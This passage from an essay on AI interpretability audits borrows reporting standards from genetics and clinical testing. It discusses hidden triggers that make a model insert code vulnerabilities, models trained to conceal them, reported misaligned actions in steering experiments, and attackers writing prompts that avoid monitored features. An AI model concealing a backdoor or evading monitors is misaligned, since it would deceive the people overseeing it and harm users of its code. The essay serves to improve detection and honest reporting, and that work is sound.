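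The choice of measure matters most for rare hazards. Witte and colleagues examined 32 variants linked to schizophrenia, eight of which were rare changes in the number of copies of a stretch of DNA. Some of these changes raise the risk more than 25-fold. The 32 variants explained 2.5–3% of heritability, but up to ten times that share of the extra risk to patients' siblings. Witte and colleagues recommend heritability or a similar measure because rare, high-risk variants affect it less, which suits researchers who want a stable overall figure. A developer worried about rare catastrophes also needs a measure that is sensitive to them.

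Witte and colleagues also recommend recalculating each percentage under a range of assumptions about the total, which is uncertain. A developer reporting loss recovered could easily do this by giving one figure for removing the layer and another for replacing the layer's output with the average output.

### Estimating how much the labels miss

Geneticists used GREML to estimate how much all the measured variants together contributed before they could identify most of the ones that mattered. A developer with labelled examples of a hazard, such as harmful requests, could do something similar by training one detector on the features with tested labels, another on all the features, and a third on the model's original activity.

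Suppose that, at the same rate of false alarms, the three detectors catch 60%, 80% and 95% of harmful requests. The 20-point gap between the first two would come from information in features that nobody has properly interpreted, and the 15-point gap between the last two from information missing from the features altogether. In this case, better labels would help slightly more than a better dictionary. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that their probes did worse on an autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activity, which is the kind of loss a better dictionary might fix.

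The method can't estimate the total for a hazard that nobody has examples of. It would therefore improve detection claims more than absence claims.

### Fresh data, rival methods and controls

Standard errors keep readers from mistaking noise for a real result. The 129% that Wainschtein and colleagues reported for a liver enzyme looks impossible, but its standard error was 26 percentage points, so the true share could be 100% or less.

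Measuring effects again on new data guards against a different error, which geneticists call the winner's curse. A variant that stands out in one study often does so partly by chance, so its effect tends to look smaller in the next. If a developer tests 1,000 features that have no effect on a behaviour, and measures each with a standard error of 1 percentage point, the largest effect will appear to be about 3 points. When the developer measures that feature again on new prompts, the estimate should be close to zero. The 8–9% rate of misaligned actions in the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the highest of several, so it might also be lower on new scenarios.

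A second method helps most when researchers know how its biases differ from those of the first. Wainschtein and colleagues estimated the heritability of height from the same genomes in two ways and got 0.709 and 0.862. They expected a difference because people tend to choose similar partners, which affects the two methods differently. Correcting the higher estimate for partner choice lowered it to 0.702. For education, the same correction lowered the higher estimate from 0.464 to 0.353, close to the other method's 0.347.

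Two interpretability methods that use the same autoencoder can agree because they share its errors. A better test would compare an analysis based on autoencoder features with one based on neurons, or with a behavioural audit.

Geneticists also check their methods on outcomes that genes should hardly affect, such as how far north someone is born. In *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*, Hu, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) searched for variants linked to this outcome. They found 470 apparent links with the usual correction for ancestry, but seven when they described ancestry in more detail. A developer could similarly run its audit on copies of a model that should not contain the hazard. If the auditors reported a mechanism for deception in half of those copies, the same report about the real model would be weak evidence that it had one.

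### Testing where the result will be used

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up a person's relevant alleles, each weighted by its estimated effect. Most people in the studies used to build these scores have European ancestry, and the scores are much less accurate for others. Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, tested scores for dozens of traits in Britain and the United States. On average, the scores explained about half as much variance in people with South Asian ancestry as in people with European ancestry, a third as much in those with East Asian ancestry, and a quarter as much in those with African ancestry. The loss also varied by trait. In British participants with African ancestry, scores for blood measurements kept 36% of their accuracy, whereas scores for education and cognition kept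 only 12%.

The scores may fail even though the variants have much the same effects across ancestries. Hu and colleagues studied 8,003 people in the UK Biobank with African ancestry, many of whom also had some European ancestry, and calculated separate scores for their African and European stretches of DNA. The scores for the European stretches predicted traits about as well as they do in people with only European ancestry, but the scores for the African stretches did about a third as well. They estimate that the true effects of variants have a correlation of 0.98 between the two ancestries.

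This is probably because a score mostly uses variants that tag the ones affecting the trait, and good tags in one population are often poor ones in another. However, an earlier study using a different method estimated the correlation in true effects at only about 0.5, and Hu and colleagues can't fully explain the discrepancy.

A detector can fail for a similar reason. A probe trained to detect harmful intent might partly detect punctuation, as Google DeepMind's may have done. It could then miss harmful intent in text punctuated differently, even if the model represents that intent exactly as before.

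It is also hard to predict where a score will fail. In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the genetic distance of 69,500 people from the people used to build the scores. For height, this distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual prediction accuracy. For white blood cell counts, the variance explained within groups fell almost to zero even at a short distance. For type 2 diabetes, the score identified a larger share of cases among the most distant people, while the share of its positive predictions that were correct stayed about the same.

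A developer can't assume that a probe will work on a new kind of prompt just because the prompts look similar to old ones. It needs to test the probe on samples from real use and report both missed cases and false alarms. This is expensive and may require users' permission, but skipping it is risky because failures can be hard to notice. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector doesn't raise an error when it stops working.

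Results for body-mass index also support testing in new populations. Alemu and colleagues found that the usual score kept only 5% of its accuracy in people with African ancestry, while a score built from comparisons within families kept 34%. The usual score may therefore have relied partly on patterns of geography or upbringing specific to the European sample. Similarly, if an explanation of a model works on only one set of prompts, researchers should suspect that it describes those prompts more than it describes the model.

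### Sorting what remains

Dividing the residual by type helps researchers decide what to do next. *Laboratory testing for preconception/prenatal carrier screening* (Guha, Reddi and colleagues, 2024) lists what each carrier-testing technology can detect. Standard short-read sequencing, for example, has trouble with stretches of DNA that closely resemble others, and with long repeats such as those that cause fragile X syndrome. Reading more DNA in the same way won't solve these problems, so laboratories need other methods for the affected genes.

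A model's residual also has parts that need different remedies. Researchers can study unlabelled features further, but reconstruction error may need a different kind of dictionary. Attribution graphs don't explain why attention heads attend to particular words, so that requires another tool. To learn how a model behaves in untested situations, researchers need more varied prompts, which no new tool can replace.

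Some of these parts, such as the causes of attention patterns, have no percentage. A developer should list them as unmeasured. Otherwise, a reader who sees percentages that add up to 100 will assume nothing is missing.

### How to report that a search found nothing

Medical laboratories have detailed rules for reporting that a test found nothing. *Recommendations for reporting results of diagnostic genomic testing* (Deans, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) advises against the words "positive" and "negative" because they are ambiguous. It recommends that each report specify which parts of which genes the laboratory examined and, where appropriate, the detection rate in the patient's population.

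Negative results from cancer tests that look for tumour DNA in the blood need particular care, because some tumours release very little DNA. *Reporting of molecular test results from cell-free DNA analyses* notes that in lung cancer these tests detect only 70–75% of the relevant variants. Its expert recommendations are therefore to write "not detected" rather than "absence of mutation(s)", and to warn that mutations below the test's detection limit may still be present.

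When a laboratory tests someone for a variant already known in the family, it can also test DNA from a relative who carries the variant. If the method misses the variant in the relative, the laboratory knows not to trust the method. *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing*, which cover hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, require the report of a negative result to state the test's limitations if DNA from a carrier in the family was not available. A planted hazard is the same kind of control, and a developer that has not used one should say so.

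A single detection rate may not be enough. Labcorp (2026), a testing company, publishes separate figures for different populations. For one gene behind a severe inherited skin disease, its test detects 99% of carriers in the general population, and a negative result lowers the risk of being a carrier from 1 in 443 to 1 in 44,200. Among people with South Asian ancestry, the test detects 97% of carriers, and a negative result lowers the risk from 1 in 149 to 1 in 4,900, which is still about nine times the risk in the general population after the same result. A developer should likewise give separate detection rates for different hazards, especially those that a model has learned to conceal.

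Barez and colleagues give similar advice for interpretability. They say researchers should state which tools they used and what fraction of the model they examined, rather than claim that "no deception circuit exists". For example, researchers could report finding no such circuit among the connections and components with the top 10% of attribution scores. This is a clear improvement, but it omits the detection rate, so a reader would not know whether the researchers would have recognised a deception circuit in the part they examined.

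### Do reporting standards work?

Geneticists have a formal standard for reporting polygenic scores that predict disease. Wand, Lambert and colleagues set it out in *Improving reporting standards for polygenic scores in risk prediction studies* (2021). It lists 22 items to report, including the ancestry of the participants, the score's accuracy in people outside the original sample, its intended use and its limitations. They also ask researchers to publish the variants and weights so that others can calculate the score.

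According to the PHG Foundation's *Bringing order to polygenic score reporting*, about 40% of 231 publications on polygenic scores didn't contain enough information for anyone to repeat the calculation. A reporting standard had existed since 2011, but Wand and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers followed it. They hoped leading journals would make the new standard compulsory. *Polygenic risk scores in clinical applications*, a 2026 review, still describes the documentation of many research scores as insufficient.

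A voluntary standard for AI developers would probably have the same problem, and developers have commercial reasons to prefer favorable figures. Regulators or large customers would have to require the standard.

Publishing in full is also riskier for a model than for a polygenic score. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which features a monitor watches could write prompts that don't activate them. A developer could instead publish its detection rates and let outside auditors examine the features in private.

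### Habits that should stay in genetics

Adding up separate effects is a reasonable default for most human traits but not for models, because backup components and unusual combinations of conditions can make the total badly wrong. Developers should check the total by ablating components together.

Population averages are a poor guide to the worst cases. Even in genetics, Wand and colleagues say that judging whether a score is clinically useful requires looking at the extremes, such as how many people exceed a risk threshold that matters for treatment. For a model, the extremes include any prompt an attacker can find.

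Developers also shouldn't use variance explained to measure importance. It gives little weight to rare mechanisms and none to a mechanism that is always active to the same degree. Witte and colleagues similarly point out that an allele that everyone carries can raise the average risk of a disease but can't explain why some people get it and others don't. By the earlier formula, a mechanism active on a fraction *f* of tokens contributes *f*(1 − *f*)*a*² to the variance, which is zero when *f* is 1. A mechanism that made a model favour its developer's products in every answer could therefore contribute nothing to the variance.

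### What geneticists can't do

Some useful practices have no equivalent in human genetics. Researchers can plant hazards in copies of a model, and they can keep the original and examine it again when better tools appear.

Running the same tasks with and without an intervention gives a more precise estimate of its effect. Suppose a model inserts vulnerabilities in 20 of 1,000 programming tasks, and suppressing a feature reduces this to 10. If the two rates came from different sets of 1,000 tasks, the difference of 1 percentage point would have a standard error of about 0.54 points, so it could be chance. If the developer ran the same tasks both times, and suppression prevented ten failures without causing any new ones, the standard error would be about 0.31 points, which is much stronger evidence from the same number of runs.

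Because developers can also intervene on any part of a model, they have less excuse than geneticists for relying on correlations. But outside researchers often see only a commercial model's replies, so these advantages mostly belong to the company whose claims need checking.

### A sample statement for an invented audit

Suppose a developer searches a model for a hidden trigger that would make it insert vulnerabilities into code. The developer then announces that it explained 82% of the model's activity and found no trigger. Both statements are true, but they would reassure readers far more than the evidence justifies. A better report would include the following information.

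| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 15,000 programming sessions sampled at random from a month of real use, and 5,000 sessions written to give a model a reason for sabotage. All were in English and shorter than two hours. |
| Coverage: variance explained | 82% on real sessions, 71% on written ones |
| Coverage: influence on the output that passes through features with tested labels | 34% on real sessions, 22% on written ones |
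| Residual influence on written sessions | 41% passes through features without tested labels, and 37% comes from reconstruction error |
| Not measured | Why attention heads attended to particular words; the effects of inactive features |
| Detection rate, copies not trained to conceal a planted trigger | 24 of 30, or 80% (95% confidence interval 61–92%) |
| Detection rate, copies trained to conceal a planted trigger | 9 of 30, or 30% (15–49%) |
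| False alarms | 2 of 20 copies with no planted trigger |
| Result for the real model | Trigger not detected |
| Permitted claim | "Our auditors did not detect a hidden trigger. In tests, the same search found about 30% of the concealed triggers we had planted." |

The developer should base its claim on the 30% rate, because a model with a hidden trigger might well conceal it. By the residual-risk formula, an estimated 10% chance of such a trigger before the audit falls to 7.2% after it. The confidence interval for the detection rate puts this remaining risk between 5.4% and 8.6%, and it could be higher if natural triggers are harder to find than planted ones.
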